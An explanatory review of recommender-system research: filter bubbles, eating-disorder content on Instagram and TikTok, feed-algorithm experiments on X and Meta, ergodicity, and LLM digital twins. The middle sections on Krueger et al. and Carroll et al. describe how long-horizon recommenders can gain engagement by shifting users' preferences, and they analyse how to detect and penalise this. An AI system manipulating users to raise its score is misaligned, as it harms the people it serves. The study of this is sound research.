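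These results suggest that better personalisation need not push everyone towards the same few hits, the way most of the recommenders did in the simulated Amazon shop. But the experiment compared a good personalised recommender with a slightly better one, so it can't show whether Netflix viewing is narrower than it would be with no recommender.

An earlier experiment on Spotify came closer to that question by comparing personalised recommendations with unpersonalised ones. According to Aridor and colleagues, it found that personalisation can spread consumption across more products. This finding is for all listeners combined, so each person's listening could still have narrowed.

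For individuals, the 1.2% rise in different titles is mildly reassuring, but the measure ignores similarity, so ten crime dramas count as ten titles. All six authors worked for Netflix during the project. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, nor can they repeat the company's earlier estimates of what its recommendations add.

### Users who are already vulnerable

An average over millions of subscribers could easily hide harm to a small group. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story from October 2025, describes an internal study by Meta, Instagram's owner. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined a sample of what they had seen there over three months.

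For the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of the content focused on bodies or was close to eating-disorder material, such as posts that judged body types, compared with 3.3% for the others. Adding other sensitive content, including posts about risky behaviour and suffering, raised the figures to 27% and 13.6%.

Meta's researchers wrote that it was "not possible to establish the causal direction" of these findings. The posts may have made the teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for them. Something else could explain both, such as an interest in fashion or fitness that leads teenagers to follow certain accounts and compare themselves with the people in them. The percentages also don't separate what Instagram recommended from what the teenagers had chosen to follow. They aren't evidence that anyone's feed drifted towards worse content over time, because each group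 has only one figure.

Jenny Radesky, a professor of paediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. That is possible, but to show it, the study would need to compare each teenager's recommendations with an unpersonalised feed. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the research demonstrated the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers see.

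Even if the teenagers were looking for these posts, Instagram would still have to decide whether to supply them. It couldn't do this well at the time of the study, because its screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The tools were designed to detect posts that broke the rules, and most of this content didn't break them.

Research on TikTok gives more evidence about the recommender's role. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reviews a study by Griffiths and others of more than a million videos from histories that users had donated. People with eating disorders were much more likely than others to get dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them, for example by liking them. The difference in active engagement was therefore too small to account for how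 many more of these videos they got.

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that TikTok responds to passive signals such as watch time. Someone recovering from anorexia may find it hard to look away from a video about restrictive dieting, and a recommender can't distinguish this from interest. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the user's impulsive self would be training the feed. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the weight of watch time for these users.

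For *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young adults in Britain with experience of disordered eating about seeing large amounts of such content on TikTok. Some described starting with videos about recovery and later getting more harmful ones. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common this is, and the participants can't know what else TikTok would have shown them. But they describe a change over time, which the Meta study couldn't capture.

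The evidence therefore best supports a kind of drift in which a feed follows what its user does. This drift can last for weeks, as it did after the sleep campaign, or largely fade within a few dozen videos, as it did for the bots that changed their viewing on YouTube. YouTube didn't lead partisan viewers beyond what they chose, and improving Netflix's recommender made viewing less concentrated. These findings offer little reassurance about people with eating disorders, because their feeds hardly affect a platform's averages. A system that follows what they do may be responding to attention they would rather not give.

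## Do recommendations change people's views and tastes?

A feed can closely track a user's views and tastes while also changing them. The YouTube audit couldn't test for this because it used bots, which have no opinions. People who worry about it often conflate three claims: that a recommender could score better by changing its users, that real recommenders do change them, and that companies designed them to. Theory and simulations can show what would raise a system's score, and experiments on people can show whether anyone changed, but neither can establish what a company intended.

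### Users who are easier to predict

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender's click predictions can become more accurate because the system improves or because its users become easier to predict. A news site that promotes angry articles might turn calm readers into angry ones, or it might drive the calm readers away. Accuracy could rise in either case, so a rise wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind.

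Whether a system learns to get more clicks by changing its users depends largely on how far into the future it counts clicks. In an invented example, someone has a 60% chance of clicking on a cookery video and a 50% chance of clicking on an angry political clip. Each angry clip also winds them up a little, which raises their chance of clicking on every later video by 2 percentage points. A one-step predictor compares only the current chances of a click, so it always chooses cookery. Showing the angry clip would lose 0.10 expected clicks now and add 0.02 on each later video, but the predictor doesn't count the later gains.

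A system that plans over a long horizon does count them. Such systems typically use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future matters: a click on the next video counts *γ* times as much as a click now, a click on the one after that *γ*² times as much, and so on. Showing the angry clip pays if

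0.02 × (*γ* + *γ*² + *γ*³ + …) = 0.02 × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) > 0.10,

which is true when *γ* is above about 0.83. Nobody has to tell the system to make people angrier. It has an incentive to do so only in the sense that doing so would raise its score.

Krueger and colleagues found that setting *γ* to zero doesn't always fix the problem. They tested it with a simple game in which a program can give up half a point in the current round to gain a whole point in the next. A program that maximises only its current reward should never make this trade, and ordinary training almost never produced one that did.

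The researchers then added an outer loop. It trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that had paid in the previous round tended to score higher, so the outer loop copied them, and paying often spread. Even without an outer loop, one standard learning method kept paying 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because its current choice usually matched its previous one and it mistakenly credited the current choice with the previous one's reward.

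A company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best long-term engagement is running something like this outer loop by hand. Even if each version predicts only the next click, the company could end up selecting for influence over users. This is an extrapolation, since Krueger and colleagues tested only small programs.

The researchers applied the outer loop to a toy news recommender. In this simulation, seeing a topic in the top position always increases a reader's interest in it, and readers come back less often if the top article doesn't interest them. The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also produced larger changes in readers' interests and in who used the service. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Because the simulation assumed that recommendations influence readers, the result shows only that a change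 in training method can increase that influence.

### What a simulated user would once have wanted

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed measuring a recommender's influence on users' preferences before a company releases it. They simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever is convenient. For example, a simulated user who expects to see mostly action films gradually comes to like them. Some preferences also make users' choices more predictable, so a recommender gets more engagement from users who hold them.

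Ordinary engagement measures can't detect when a recommender has changed a user's tastes, because they value each item by the preferences the user has at the time. If a recommender replaced someone's tastes and then satisfied the new ones, it would look like a success. Carroll and colleagues therefore also valued the chosen items by the preferences the user started with, and by those the user would have developed if shown random items. The second set allows for people's preferences changing anyway.

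| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender, but the items its users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The one-step recommender also changed users' preferences, but by less. A system can therefore change its users' preferences even when it has no incentive to, as in the models where taste grows with exposure.

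For the last row, Carroll and colleagues added both alternative values to the training goal to penalise the recommender for changing people's preferences in ways that wouldn't otherwise have happened. They describe the loss in engagement as slight, but it is about 30% of the engagement the unpenalised long-horizon system achieved, and few companies would willingly give up that much.

The method can use ordinary logs to train a model of how preferences change, and the recommender then trains on that model instead of on people. In the simulation this worked almost as well as knowing the true rules. But the method relies on an assumption about how people choose among items given their preferences, and that assumption was correct in the main tests. The researchers had also set up the simulation so that a recommender would score better by shifting people's preferences. They wrote in 2022 that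 nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Seven weeks with X's algorithm on or off

The best evidence that a platform's own feed algorithm changes political views comes from a field experiment on X in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). X let people choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed, so the researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. X had no part in the study.

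At the start, 76% of these people were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for chronological-feed users and one that switched it off for algorithmic-feed users.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
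| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching on the algorithm moved people's views in a conservative direction. They gave 4.7 percentage points more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The priorities score moves in steps of a third, so a 4.7-point rise is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up a step while everyone else stays put.

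With so many survey questions, a few differences could arise by chance. But when Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, the people they had switched to the algorithm scored 0.12 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

Switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on partisanship or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. The combined estimate was −0.004 standard deviations. The algorithm seems to have changed what people thought about the news without changing which party they sided with. Views changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats.

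Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. A small sample can't explain this, because this half of the study had about three times as many people as the other.

### The accounts people kept

To find out what the algorithm was promoting, some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their chronological and algorithmic feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts showed a smaller difference, at 32.0% and 33.0%. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists, and only 11.3% of its posts came from news outlets, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed.

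People who had been switched to the algorithm also began following more conservative activists. As a result, by the end of the study their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If they had turned the algorithm off then, they would still have seen much of the content it had introduced them to. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that long-standing users of the algorithmic feed had already followed accounts in this way, which would explain why switching it off changed so little.

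The table fits this account well. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm had views much like those of people who had been using it all along, and only the group that stayed on the chronological feed stands out. But the researchers didn't decide who was using which feed at the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for hard news. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but a trait nobody measured, such as a desire for control, might affect both the choice of feed and the response to new content.

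There is good evidence that switching the algorithm on has an effect. It is plausible that the effect persists after the algorithm is switched off, but a direct test would require switching it on for a random group and later switching it off for half of them. New followers also seem too few to explain the whole effect, since the share of people following any conservative account rose by less than the share whose views of Zelensky changed.

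The experiment doesn't show that X set out to make its users more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so a system built only to promote engaging posts might have produced the same tilt. But a company could also produce it on purpose, and researchers can't tell from survey answers whether it was intended.

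### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta had tried something similar on a larger scale. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports the main experiment. For three months, the researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. But the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation on issues or political knowledge.

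Two related experiments also left political attitudes unchanged. One removed reshared posts, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% but left people knowing less about the news (Annenberg School for Communication, *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*). The other reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*).

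Meta's involvement is a reason for caution, but it probably doesn't explain the null results. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the company could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they published.

Meta drew a stronger conclusion than the experiments support. Its president of global affairs, Clegg (2023), wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarisation. But the participants were already using those platforms, so taking the algorithm away can show whether three months without it undoes any effect, but not what it did to them when they first joined.

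### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead made recommendations more one-sided than usual. They built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each of the following videos from a list of four. Some participants saw lists in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while others saw evenly split lists. A session had up to five videos and lasted 23 minutes on average.

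The slanted lists changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points, about as much as if people had picked from the lists at random. Among liberals, it rose by 6 points. Most estimated effects on policy attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, both in one of the minimum-wage studies, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For conservatives in the gun-control study, the results rule out effects much larger than 0.04, equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question.

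The experiments could detect persuasion. Among moderates given slanted recommendations, those whose first video was conservative ended up with slightly more conservative views than those whose first video was liberal. With balanced recommendations, the first video made no detectable difference. This may hint that slanted recommendations prolong the first video's influence, but a detectable effect in only one group is weak evidence that the groups differ.

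A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage. For some, the videos became steadily more extreme, and for others they stayed at the same level. This made no difference to their opinions either. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people, but their results count against the idea that an evening of one-sided recommendations radicalises the average viewer.

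### Can all these results be right?

The Meta and X studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it, and the same switch had no political effect on X either. The results differ directly only for people on X who were new to the algorithm or returning to it, a group the Meta study did not have. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether provide some further support, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised.

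Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Neither study found an effect on affective polarisation, which reflects loyalties that people may have held for decades. The views that shifted on X were about topics in the news at the time, such as the Trump investigations, on which people may have had less settled opinions.

The length of an experiment can't fully explain null results, though Euronews (2023) quotes the Meta researchers raising it as a possible explanation. What a change adds to or removes from the feed may matter more. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X during the 2024 campaign that changed the position of posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. In ten days, this shifted people's feelings about the other party by about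 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Three months of a chronological feed on Facebook had no detectable effect, perhaps because it reduced incivility but also increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources.

Some effects may also be too small for these studies to detect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The Meta experiments could reliably detect effects of about 0.03 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed an effect this small. The reduction isn't obviously trivial, because it included a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties, which has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

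The platforms also differ. X was unusually political in 2023 and its algorithm favoured one side, so the same experiment on Instagram might well have found no effect. None of these studies changed the feed for everyone, either. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may influence attitudes indirectly, by rewarding people for posting certain kinds of content. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds misses this, because all its participants still see posts written for the existing algorithm.

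### Tastes are a separate question

These experiments measured people's views on parties, policies and politicians. They didn't test whether months of recommendations had changed anyone's taste in music, films or food, so they can't show whether the assumptions in the models of Jiang, Kalimeris and Carroll are realistic. Party loyalty may be harder to shift than a liking for crime dramas, but people are also much more likely to tire of crime dramas than of their party.

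In the X experiment, people chose to follow new accounts, which is the closest the results come to showing a change of taste. But someone who follows a conservative activist after seeing a few posts may have acquired a new interest or discovered an account they would have liked all along. The same ambiguity applies to the sleep campaign on the Chinese video app, where people watched more after the recommender tried something new.

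To separate the two, researchers could randomly vary what people are shown for several months, then let everyone choose from the same catalogue without recommendations. Everyone would need to sample the same items before choosing, so that familiarity couldn't explain any difference in their choices. If people still preferred what they had been shown most, their tastes would have changed.

Even then, someone would have to decide whether the change was bad. If a listener comes to love jazz because a streaming service kept suggesting it, their preferences have shifted, and Carroll and colleagues' penalty would count against the recommender. The researchers accept this, and they treat a large departure from the preferences people would otherwise have developed as a reason to investigate, because they have no general test for which changes people would welcome.

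## Do patterns found across people hold for one person?

A system can misjudge someone even if their tastes never change, because it bases many of its predictions about them on data from other people. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) use this example in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* to distinguish patterns across different people (between-person) from patterns in one person over time (within-person).

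### Three viewers

Suppose three people tell a streaming service how long they watched on each of two nights and how satisfied they felt, from 0 to 10.

| Viewer | One night | Another night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 hour, satisfaction 7 | 2 hours, satisfaction 6 | 1.5 hours, satisfaction 6.5 |
| Eli | 3 hours, satisfaction 8 | 4 hours, satisfaction 7 | 3.5 hours, satisfaction 7.5 |
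| Fay | 5 hours, satisfaction 9 | 6 hours, satisfaction 8 | 5.5 hours, satisfaction 8.5 |

People who watch more are more satisfied on average, yet each viewer's satisfaction falls by a point when they watch an extra hour. If the service ignores who gave which report and fits a straight line to all six, it finds a correlation of about +0.66 and the formula

predicted satisfaction = 6.2 + 0.37 × hours

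Now suppose the system is deciding whether to use autoplay to keep Dana watching for four hours instead of two. The formula predicts that Dana's satisfaction will rise from 6.9 to 7.7, but if Dana's own pattern continued, it would fall from 6 to 4.

The service might not suspect anything, because the formula is never more than a point out on the six reports. It would also be useful for guessing which of two strangers is more satisfied. The slope is misleading about Dana because it averages two patterns. The slope across the viewers' personal averages is +0.5, and the slope within each viewer is −1. About 91% of the variation in viewing hours is between viewers, so the between-person slope gets most of the weight:

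0.91 × 0.5 + 0.09 × (−1) ≈ 0.37

More nights of data wouldn't correct this if people's habits still differed much more than their nights did.

The within-person slope isn't necessarily a treatment effect either. Dana may watch longer after a bad day, in which case the bad day could explain both the extra hour and the lower satisfaction. To find out what autoplay does, the service would have to switch it on for randomly chosen nights.

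### The conditions for generalising

A process is ergodic if measuring many people once gives the same statistics as measuring one person many times. This requires two conditions, which Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) call homogeneity and stationarity in *Ergodicity in psychology*. Homogeneity means everyone follows the same dynamics, with the same average, variability and relations between measures. Stationarity means those dynamics stay the same over time.

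*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2021) illustrates ergodicity with a spreadsheet that has a row for each person and a column for each occasion. In an ergodic process, the average and spread down any column match those along any row. If smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, everyone would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

Dana, Eli and Fay react identically to an extra hour, but they don't meet the homogeneity condition because their averages differ. Stationarity can also fail, as in Hamaker and Schuurman's example of a student who finds maths less frustrating as they get better at it.

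Hardly any human behaviour could pass such a strict test. But in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a reply to Fisher and colleagues, Adolf and Fried argue that a group result can still apply to individuals once researchers account for the relevant differences between them. In the example, subtracting each viewer's averages from their reports is enough, because every viewer then has a slope of −1. A recommender can do something similar by giving each user their own offset, as matrix factorisation does for ratings. An offset wouldn't be enough if some viewers enjoyed the extra hour and others regretted it. Random assignment also deals with differences between people, but it establishes an effect only for the average person.

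### How much people differ

To see how often group results apply to individuals, Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six samples of people who had answered repeated surveys about their mood or symptoms, or had their heart activity recorded. For nine pairs of measures, they calculated each person's correlation over time and the correlation across people on each occasion.

| Pair of measures | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Spread between occasions | Spread between persons |
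|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoiding activities | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Positive and negative mood, in people with depression | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The average correlations agreed reasonably well for four of the nine pairs. But individuals' correlations always varied more than the group's did from one occasion to another, two to four times as much. This is the source of the paper's often-repeated claim that variance is up to four times larger within individuals than within groups, although the ratio compares standard deviations, shown in the last two columns.

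It is easy to read too much into the fourfold figure, because the group correlations came from largely the same people on different occasions and so had little reason to vary much. The individual results are better evidence. The correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 for one person to 0.89 for another. If everyone had the same underlying correlation, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07 with about 130 reports each, and the actual figure was three times that. People did differ in these samples, but most of the samples included many people with psychiatric diagnoses, and none included data on clicks or viewing.

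A larger study found that the direction of a pattern can also reverse. *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) analysed existing brain scans of more than 4,000 participants in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, who did a task that required them to react quickly but sometimes hold back. In several brain networks, activity and reaction time were related in one direction when the researchers compared people's averages and in the opposite direction when they followed each person from trial to trial.

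Even the categories used to describe how people differ may not fit one person. Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five, which they derived by comparing many people. Lundh (2023) reports in *Person, Population, Mechanism* that when Molenaar and Campbell analysed each person's answers over time, they found two, three or four dimensions, depending on the person. The numbers in a recommender's user vector also come largely from comparing people, so they may be a poor guide to how one person varies from night to night.

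### Twins built from 500 answers

Researchers have used digital twins to test whether a system does better when it knows far more about a person. A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. The largest test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), used a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers put all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article.

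They compared these twins with simpler personas. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the model's, where the gap is a share of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the model distinguishes people who gave high answers to a question from those who gave low ones.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
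| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Full twins, built from more than 500 of a person's answers, were no more accurate than demographic personas built from 14 facts, but they ranked people better. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point on average, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

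A correlation of 0.2 is weak, since it accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the demographic personas' answers than to those of the people the twins represented.

The language model may not be the main problem. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional model, separately for each outcome, on the same profiles and up to 650 people's answers to the new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as this model did with 180 people's answers, even though they had seen nobody's answers to the new question. These results suggest that the profiles contain limited information about how someone will answer an unfamiliar question, which would also limit a stronger language model.

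Social media posts seem even less reliable. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models' answers weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and more text didn't reliably reduce the errors. The models often placed people with very high or low scores too close to the middle. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better.

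### Why some twins look much better

An earlier study by Park and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated it across questions for each person, whereas they calculated their own across people for each question. The choice makes a large difference, as another invented example shows. The same three viewers rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a system gives all three twins the average rating for each statement.

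| | "Honesty matters to me" | "I enjoy action films" | "I like adverts" | Correlation with twin, across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Eli | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Fay | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Every twin | 6 | 4 | 2 | |

The twins contain nothing personal, but they have excellent correlations with all three people. We can split any answer into two parts:

answer = typical answer to the question + the person's departure from it

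When the correlation is calculated across questions, a twin can raise its score by reproducing typical answers, which vary a lot from question to question. For example, nearly everyone values honesty more than adverts. A correlation across people compares answers to a single question, so the typical answer is constant and the score depends only on predicting how each person differs from it. The identical twins in the example can't predict these differences at all. Peng and colleagues count the correlation as zero when a model gives everyone the same answer.

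Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both across people and across questions. They used the same panel as Peng and colleagues for some tests and a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic for others. The correlations across questions were consistently higher. In a set of 17 decision-making tasks, most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce. Choosing relevant information helped more than adding information. For predicting personality, answers closely related to the traits worked nearly as well as the full profile.

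A correlation across questions is a reasonable measure for a system that picks which of several films a person would like best, but a list of films ranked by overall popularity could also score well on it. To show that a system has learned something about the individual, researchers need to compare it with one that predicts the typical answer for everyone.

### Can a twin replace a missing participant?

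If digital twins could predict who would give unusual answers, researchers could recruit fewer people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, using 12 experiments on judgement and decision-making from the same panel. They used existing twin answers from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model than the one in Peng and colleagues' main test.

Twins can reproduce an experiment's average result without usefully predicting how each participant answers. In an experiment on framing, which tests whether people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for humans and 0.94 for twins. But among people who had seen the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

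Wang and colleagues then asked whether twins could rescue a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants. Their method uses the real participants to correct the twins' average error. After that correction, the twins add precision only if they can tell who will answer above or below average. With unlimited twins, the largest possible reduction in the variance of the estimate is the square of the correlation, *ρ*². To replace the missing tenth, the twins need

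*ρ*² > 1 − 0.90, so *ρ* > about 0.32

The highest correlation in any of the 12 experiments was 0.26. The twins never fully offset any of the 500 shortfalls simulated for each experiment at its full size.

These tasks may be unusually hard to predict. When people in the panel repeated a set of such tasks, they gave the same answer only about 82% of the time. The researchers therefore added a test in which American Democrats and Republicans guessed how the other party saw them. This test was more favourable because the twins had a directly relevant fact, the person's party. GPT-5.4 reached an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the best model reduced the variance by 6.9%. Longer personal descriptions helped some models reproduce the average results and made others worse.

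### What one person's data can support

The opposite approach is to fit a separate model to each person, using only that person's data. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with two others, using phone data collected from 24 students for up to a year. The students rated their mood and stress once a day, while their phones recorded movement, location and screen use. After discarding days with poor data, the researchers had 2,786 daily records, an average of about 116 per student, each with 21 measures of behaviour.

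A general model, which applied the same patterns to everyone, predicted poorly on new data. A model that also used each student's identity had the best balance of accuracy and stability. Its predictive power came mostly from that identity, so it had mainly learned which students tended to be happy or stressed, much as a user offset would. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that phone use can reveal when a particular student is having a bad day. Models fitted separately to each student found different patterns in different students, but they were unreliable.

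Earlier phone studies sometimes found that person-specific models predicted better. The results probably vary because of the amount of data. A person's own records describe the right person but are few, so chance strongly influences what a model learns from them, while other people's records are plentiful but may describe a different pattern.

To see the trade-off, suppose that the streaming service now has thousands of viewers and wants to know how an extra hour relates to each one's satisfaction. The true slopes average −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between viewers. An estimate from one viewer's own nights has a standard error of 2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of nights. The service can use that estimate, use the average slope for everyone, or combine them, giving the viewer's own estimate a weight of

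weight = 0.5²/(0.5² + standard error²)

| Nights of data | Typical error, own data | Typical error, average slope | Typical error, combined | Weight on own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 80% |

With four nights of data, the average slope is twice as accurate as one estimated from the viewer's own data, which becomes more accurate only after 16 nights. Combining the two is more accurate than using either alone, however many nights there are. The penalty on large values in matrix factorisation similarly keeps estimates for someone with few ratings close to the average. But the service must calculate a slope for each viewer and then average those slopes. If it pooled the raw reports, it could get a positive slope, as it did for Dana, and more data from other people would not correct the sign.

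The combined estimate is best on average but can be poor for some viewers. For a viewer whose satisfaction doesn't change with an extra hour, the estimate would typically be −0.8 after four nights, almost the same as for everyone else. After 64 nights it would be about −0.2, provided the viewer's habits had stayed the same.

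## Does a model of a person hold from one occasion to the next?

An estimate from 64 nights of someone's viewing is a good guide to the next night only if that night resembles the earlier ones. This is the stationarity condition for ergodicity, and when it fails, even a model that closely fitted someone's past can make poor predictions. Suppose a music service has learned that someone plays jazz in the evenings, and one evening they skip the jazz track it picks. The skip has at least four possible explanations.

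| Explanation | What happened | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | They usually enjoy the track but happened to skip it | They play it when the service offers it again a few days later in the same setting |
| A changed setting | They had friends over instead of working alone | In the same weeks, they skip jazz with friends and play it alone |
| A change in the person | They have gone off jazz | For months they skip jazz in every setting, including tracks they used to play |
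| A changed catalogue or population | The service has added a lot of weak jazz, or new users with other habits have altered its predictions | They still play the old jazz tracks and skip the newly recommended ones |

A single skip is consistent with all four explanations. A service often can't use ordinary logs to tell them apart either, because the setting, the person and the catalogue may all change from one month to the next. It would have to deliberately offer some items again and record the setting each time.

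### Ratings that people don't repeat

Noise is the easiest of the four to measure, because researchers can ask people the same question again. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35% rated consistently, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

*Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), by the same researchers, scored three very simple predictors against each round of ratings. One predicted a person's average rating for the trailer, another their first rating, and the third three stars for everything. Their ranking changed from round to round. The predictor that used people's first ratings came out best in some rounds and worst in others, when even predicting three stars for everything was more accurate.

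Noise puts a floor under the error of any predictor:

typical error = √(average of *σ*² + Δ²)

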